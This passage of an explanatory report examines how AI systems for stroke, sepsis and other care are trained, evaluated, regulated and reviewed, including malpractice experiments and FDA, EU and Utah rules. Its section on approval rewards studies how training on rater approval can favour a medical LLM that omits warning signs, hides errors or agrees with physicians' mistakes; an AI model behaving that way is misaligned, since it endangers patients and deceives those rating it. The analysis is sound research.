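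The next step was to remove what was predictable before treatment. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's mRS from information available at the start, excluding treatment. Its predictions explained 70 percent of the variation in the three-month scores, so the original reward largely recorded how ill patients had been on arrival. The new reward counted only the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

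final reward = −(mRS − predicted mRS)/6

For example, suppose a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted and actual mRS of 1, and a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted mRS of 4 but recovers to 3. The first formula gives a reward of −0.07 for the mild stroke and −0.50 for the severe one. The second gives 0 and +0.17, so the reward is higher for the patient who did better than expected.

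Rhee handled the early penalty the same way, by subtracting each patient's predicted risk of worsening. The estimated gain depended heavily on the combination.

| Final reward | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated gain over physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) |
| Original | Original | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) |
| Prognosis subtracted | None | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| Prognosis subtracted | Original | −0.0065 |
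| Prognosis subtracted | Prognosis subtracted | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |

Subtracting a prognosis would not change the gain between the same two policies if the evaluation were perfect. The prediction uses only information from before treatment, so it is the same whichever drug the patient gets and changes the value of both policies equally. According to Rhee, the gain fell because sicker patients get more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, and the evaluation wrongly counted part of this pattern as an effect of treatment. But the revised formula also removes the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a near-complete recovery, so the subtraction may not account for the whole change.

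The E-value, a standard check, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away, but stroke severity was recorded and entered the estimate through the reward. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust finding.

The small p-value is also less impressive than it looks, because Rhee calculated it from 15 training and testing runs on overlapping parts of the same registry. It shows that the gain was consistent across runs, but it is much weaker evidence that the gain would extend to new patients. The gain was also tiny. One point on the mRS is worth about 0.167 in the reward, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point.

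Rhee describes the subtraction as a stress test that does not establish a treatment effect. The final figure of 0.0025 is therefore no better an estimate of how the AI's policy would affect patients, and it does not prove that the policy is useless. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may remove up to 27 percent of a real benefit. These hospitals also had little room to improve, since more than 80 percent of patients with an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes already received anticoagulants.

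Two other results are consistent with the stress test. Among 35,744 patients with a score at one year, the subtraction reduced a gain of 0.0133 to −0.0004. A separate analysis without reinforcement learning found no significant difference in repeat strokes between the treatments.

### Rewards that nobody recorded

The reward in Rhee's study also had an early component, based on a stroke severity score at 24 hours. About 80 percent of records lacked this score, and the component counted as zero for those patients. The score was the only clinical information that could change between the two decisions, so the program learned little about how patients responded to the first treatment.

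Counting a missing reward as zero does more damage if the reason it is missing depends on the outcome. This is a version of the selective-labels problem from the previous section. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives the example of patients with a chronic disease who skip a questionnaire because they feel worse. The hospital may still have their next laboratory results, and the researchers use such later information to recover the missing rewards.

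In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients are doing well and 50 badly. Forty of the first group and 20 of the second return a questionnaire, so 67 percent of the answers are good. A later blood test is normal in 80 percent of the patients doing well and 20 percent of those doing badly. An ordinary model, trained on the returned questionnaires to predict answers from the blood test, would estimate that 61 percent of all 100 patients are doing well. That is still above the true 50 percent because good outcomes were too common in the training data.

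Wei and colleagues instead look for a score for each test result that averages to the correct value for both kinds of patient, 1 for those doing well and 0 for those doing badly. Here a normal test scores 4/3 and an abnormal one −1/3, since 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 and 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. Of the 40 patients who did not answer, 14 have a normal test and 26 an abnormal one, so their scores add up to 10. Adding the 40 good answers gives 50, the true number.

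The method works if, among patients who are doing equally well, a normal test is as likely in those who answer the questionnaire as in those who do not. It would fail if a nurse followed up on an unanswered questionnaire only after seeing an abnormal result. Wei and colleagues tried the method on 13,943 patients with sepsis whose rewards were all on record, deleting between 20 and 80 percent of the rewards. Its estimates stayed closer to the full-data result than those of the other methods. But the researchers chose how the rewards went missing, so the experiment could not show whether missing rewards in a real hospital meet the condition.

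### Rewards learned from clinical notes

Survival is also a crude reward, because it treats a patient who walks home and a patient who leaves on a ventilator as equal successes. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to derive a more detailed reward from discharge summaries. An LLM read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. The researchers then trained a reward model so that patients with higher scores would have higher total rewards. The model produced a reward for every four-hour step of 25,370 intensive care stays.

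Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the LLM's scores agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another. This shows that the LLM scores a summary much as a clinician would, but the clinicians read the same text, so it doesn't show whether the summary describes the patient's illness fairly. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may inherit biases from the notes. If physicians described equally good recoveries less favorably for one group of patients, the program would learn that treatment had worked less well for that group.

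The researchers judged the resulting policy by comparing patients whose physicians had followed it closely with those whose physicians had not. Closer agreement was associated with lower mortality, about as strongly as for a policy trained on survival alone. It was also associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, and these associations were stronger than for the other policies. The pattern was similar but weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

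As Tan and colleagues say, these are associations, and they have the same weakness as the AI Clinician's matching doses. The researchers adjusted for several measures of severity, but other differences in severity may remain. They also found that physicians who departed further from the policy gave more fluid and vasopressor, and took this as a sign that the policy gets good results with less treatment. But a policy that mostly recommends low or moderate doses will disagree most with physicians who gave high ones, whether or not those doses helped the patient. The reward also depends on patients' outcomes, and therefore on how ill they were at the start. It would be a natural candidate for Rhee's stress test.

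### LLMs that recommend doses

An LLM can also serve as the policy. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to imitate physicians' doses of fluid and vasopressor. Every four hours, the system draws eight suggestions from the LLM, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the highest estimated value. Another LLM writes a rationale only after this choice, so a persuasive argument cannot change the dose, but the rationale also does not show how the system chose it.

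The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death. On 500 patients held out for testing, the system's estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for physicians. The difference of 0.214 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The estimate combined fitted Q evaluation with an importance sampling correction, and fitted Q evaluation alone also gave the system a higher value than physicians.

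The 500 patients gave an effective sample size of 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The confidence interval does not reflect all of this uncertainty, because the researchers held their fitted models fixed when they calculated it. The estimate is also implausibly high. Because of discounting, the value would have been about 0.92 even if every patient had survived, so 0.881 would mean that deaths fell from 15 percent to around 2 percent. A variant of the system without one of its filters scored 1.022, which is impossible for a reward that cannot exceed 1.

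In a second hospital, with 571 patients, the estimated gain was 0.058 and the interval included zero. When Pei and colleagues replaced the language model with an ordinary numerical model in the first group of patients, the estimated value was 0.880, so the language model was not the source of the gain.

None of the papers on these sepsis and stroke systems reports a prospective trial, in which physicians would use the system with new patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that theirs was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and Pei and colleagues say prospective evaluation must come before any clinical use. Outside sepsis and stroke, reinforcement learning has been tested on patients. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested an insulin-dosing system on 16 hospital patients, too few to show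 whether it did better than physicians.

If the largest estimates for sepsis were right, a trial would need only about 70 patients in each group to detect the fall in mortality, from 15 to 2 percent, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Detecting a more believable fall, from 16 to 14 percent, would take about 5,000 in each group.

### Approval as a reward

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train the general-purpose LLMs that physicians consult, but the reward is usually based on human ratings. Raters judge the LLM's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the LLM to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Raters see the answer but not what later happens to the patient, so an answer that leaves out uncertainty can score higher than a sound one.

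Suppose an LLM reads the long record of a patient with chest pain and a swollen leg. It could give either of two answers:

- The candid answer says that a strained muscle is likely, but that the swollen leg could mean a blood clot, and recommends a scan.
- The assured answer says that the patient has a strained muscle and needs no tests. It does not mention the leg.

Raters score each answer without seeing the record or the other answer. The figures below are invented and apply to 100 such patients.

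| | Candid answer | Assured answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who do well | 99 | 90 |
| Patients the raters expect to do well | 92 | 95 |
| Raters' error | 7 too low | 5 too high |

Even careful raters might prefer the confident answer. An estimate of 95 might be good for patients with chest pain and no swollen leg, and the answer gives raters no reason to think that this patient is different. Training on their ratings would still favor the answer that harms nine more patients.

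Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters judge a model's behavior by the result they expect, given what they can see. Averaged over all cases,

raters' estimate = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training selects the policy with the highest estimated value. A policy that is truly worse than the best one available can be selected only if raters overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", in which the model gives up some real value to make a better impression. In the table, raters overestimate the assured answer by 5 points and underestimate the candid answer by 7. Because these errors add up to 12 points, the assured answer appears 3 points better when it is truly 9 points worse.

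Overjustification can also take the form of excessive care. An LLM that recommends an unnecessary scan and explains it at length may earn higher ratings than one that correctly advises waiting, if raters cannot tell that the scan was unnecessary.

Lang and colleagues also prove that several rewards may fit the same ratings even if developers know exactly what raters saw and how they interpreted it. Some of those rewards may favor bad policies.

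These mathematical results show what follows if training selects a worse policy, but not whether or how often it will. If raters knew that answers often leave out warning signs, they might expect only 88 of the 100 patients to do well after the assured answer, and would then rate the candid answer higher. The proofs also assume that training finds the policy with the highest estimate, which real training only approximates.

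The evidence from medical models is indirect. Lang and colleagues use software examples, such as an assistant that hides error messages from the person judging it. A model trained for approval might well learn to agree with a physician's mistaken hypothesis, as some LLMs did in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. But those experiments compared finished models without varying their training. A direct test would train two copies of one model, the first on ratings from people who saw only the answers and the second on ratings from people who also saw the full record. If the first copy left out more warning signs, the likely cause would be that its raters could not see the full record.

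Telling raters what happened to each patient would not fully solve the problem. In the example, the assured answer turns out well for 90 patients in 100, so a rater who learned the outcome of a single case would usually see nothing wrong with the answer. To see the difference between the answers, someone would have to compare results across many patients, including those who never had a scan.

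## Liability and rules on human review

A physician who disagrees with an AI system knows that if she is wrong, a court may later compare her decision with the software's. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the physician did not give reasonable care and that this caused an injury. A lay jury often decides what was reasonable. Courts have decided few cases involving AI, so most of the evidence on liability comes from simulated lawsuits.

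### Findings that the AI caught and the radiologist missed

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios story from November, describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in June 2025. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one involving a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the other a radiologist who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors learned about AI. The table gives results for the brain bleed case.

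| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

When a radiologist disagreed with a correct AI, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. In the lung cancer case, 79 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave the radiologist little protection. The share siding with the patient fell from 56 to 50 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling jurors the AI's error rate was the only thing that clearly helped the radiologist.

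Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as "magic" and expect it to be right. But jurors may also have reasoned sensibly that if software found the bleed, a careful radiologist could have found it too. That inference is weaker if the software flags many healthy scans, because it will then sometimes flag a hard case by luck. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could show the jury a mark that the radiologist dismissed.

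### Treatment advice that a physician accepts or rejects

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how people judge physicians who accept or reject an AI's treatment advice. Legal scholars had warned that physicians who followed an AI's unusual recommendation would risk lawsuits, because courts favor standard care. The researchers analyzed answers from 1,356 US adults, who each read about a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

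In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Nonstandard dose, AI for it | Nonstandard dose, AI against it |
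|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first survey, the AI's support raised the rating of either dose by 1.2 points, while choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.7. A physician who rejected the AI's advice to give a nonstandard dose and gave the standard one scored lower (4.55) than one who followed the advice (5.09), the opposite of what the legal scholars had feared.

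Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among US adults, but the AI's support added only 0.4 points, about a third as much as before. German physicians gave the AI's support clear weight only when the dose was nonstandard. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and every figure comes from a single hypothetical case. The ratings also measure how reasonable a decision seemed, which is not the same as a verdict.

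### How liability pushes in each case

A lawsuit is likely only when a physician follows wrong AI advice or rejects right AI advice.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | The patient usually does well, and nobody sues | The patient may be harmed, but the AI's support makes her decision look more reasonable |
| **She rejects it** | The patient may be harmed, and the AI's advice counts against her | The patient usually avoids the harm, and nobody sues |

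A physician gains no legal advantage by catching an AI's error, because an unharmed patient has no claim. When she can't tell whether the advice is right, following it is usually legally safer. Both research teams conclude that malpractice law is unlikely to keep physicians from using AI and may encourage them to use it, but the same incentive encourages over-reliance. In the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, participants rated the physician's decisions most reasonable in the two cases where she had followed wrong advice.

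For a radiologist, the pressure is mainly toward more testing. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that she considers normal, and 3 of them do show a bleed. Suppose also that she dismisses every flag and all three patients sue. If juries decide as Bernstein's participants did, she will lose 2.2 cases on average, compared with 1.7 without the AI. If she instead orders another scan for all 100 patients, she avoids those lawsuits, but 97 patients get a scan they did not need. Bernstein fears this kind of "defensive medicine".

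Physicians currently carry most of the legal risk because US malpractice law generally assigns negligence to them, while software vendors have limited exposure (AJMC, *FAQs About AI in Radiology*, 2026). The American Medical Association's (AMA) October framework would divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026). In November the AMA called for laws that protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, *Docs' AI angst*, 2026). It also wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for harm caused by products they require physicians to use.

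Such a shield could make the imbalance worse. It would clearly cover a physician who followed wrong advice, but perhaps not one who rejected correct advice, because the product would not have caused the injury. Unless lawmakers also protected reasonable disagreement with the product, physicians would have even more reason to defer to it.

### When decision support counts as a medical device

US device law is partly built on the idea that a clinician can check the software's advice. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from FDA review before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

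1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

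The current version of the FDA's guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued on January 6. The guidance is the FDA's nonbinding interpretation of four conditions set by law. Software that marks mammograms does not meet the first condition, so it is a device. An LLM that suggests diagnoses from typed symptoms and laboratory results might meet all four.

To satisfy the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which data the software needs, how it reaches a recommendation, which patients they tested it on and how well it performed. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it notes gets worse under time pressure. For example, it treats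 software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours as a device, but does not intend to enforce device rules on a similar tool that predicts long-term risk. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined "time critical", so developers of tools between these extremes have to guess.

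The fourth condition concerns only whether a clinician can review the advice. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to show that clinicians reject wrong recommendations. The experiments on explanations described earlier give little reason to assume that clinicians will do so.

Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. Manufacturers of software that meets all four conditions have no such duty under device law, however many clinicians use it. In August the FDA (2026) used a discussion paper to ask for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500. The consultation has not changed the rules.

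### Discrimination through decision support

Hospitals and clinics that use the software are subject to a different US rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programs. A revised rule explicitly extends this ban to "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term includes paper flowcharts for triage as well as software.

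Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty is ongoing, but the rule sets no error rate, test or schedule.

Checking whether a tool uses inputs such as race can miss some of the biases described in this report. The care management software that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, so this check would not have found the problem. It also would not have found the gap that widened among primary care physicians in the skin disease experiment. The general ban also covers tools without such inputs, but a hospital would have to compare decisions across groups of patients to discover either problem.

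Enforcement is uncertain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reports that the health department has reorganized and removed several of its compliance resources. In June 2026 the department announced it would not enforce parts of the rule that a court had struck down. According to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026), those parts concern the definition of sex discrimination, so the duties concerning decision support tools remain.

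### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. It requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

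Other articles require developers to collect data on how a high-risk system performs after release. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products and December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, so some hospital software may have to comply by the earlier date. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission may also limit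 the Act's application where medical device law already contains similar requirements.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how human review can be reduced step by step. In October 2026 the state allowed the company Nolla Health to use an AI to write initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) describes three stages of review.

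| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterward |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

Only the first stage is decision support as this report defines it. From the second stage on, the AI makes the decision, and a physician who finds a mistake can correct the treatment only after the first prescription has been issued. That delay is usually tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin.

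The early stages can detect common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with 1 patient in 200, there would be a 61 percent chance that the first 100 patients included no such mistake. If a physician then checked 20 prescriptions a week, she would see such a mistake about once every ten weeks, if she recognized it.

Errors that affect one group are even harder to find. Suppose one patient in ten has dark skin. The first 100 patients would include about 10 with dark skin, and even if the AI treated all 10 correctly, its true error rate on dark skin could be as high as 26 percent. After 500 patients, the rate could still be about 6 percent even if the AI had made no errors on dark skin.

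The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. This puts more risk on the company than US malpractice law usually puts on a vendor, and gives it a financial reason to find mistakes.

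### Whether review catches errors or only moves the blame

The best argument for human review is that clinicians have information the software lacks. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of AI for chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, radiologists pointed out that they could see a patient's history and earlier images, while the software analyzed only one X-ray. Some were wary of overriding the software at first but soon became comfortable doing so. This was a small set of interviews, and the radiologists' comfort is not evidence that they overrode the right results. But the large radiology experiment described earlier found that patients' histories made radiologists more accurate.

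Critics object that a reviewer can take the blame without preventing much harm. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes their argument that physicians face a "no-win" situation, in which they are expected to rely on tools they can't see into and are held fully accountable for the results.

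Which side is right in a given clinic depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how many she adds. Suppose an AI is wrong for 5 patients in 100. A reviewer who corrects half of these errors but also overturns 2 percent of the right decisions leaves 2.5 errors and adds 1.9, or 4.4 in total. If she corrects only a fifth, the total is 5.9, more than the 5 errors without review. In both cases, a court could hold her responsible for the errors that remain.

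Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and colleagues later found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a physician's malpractice risk. A hospital might therefore add a second check to appear careful to a jury, whether or not the check catches any errors.

None of the US or EU rules described here requires a hospital to measure how often its clinicians catch wrong AI advice. A hospital could measure this by adding old cases that contain known AI errors to a reviewer's usual work, much as airport security services test screeners with images of fake weapons. If a reviewer caught the errors in half of 40 such cases, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from one who approves nearly everything.
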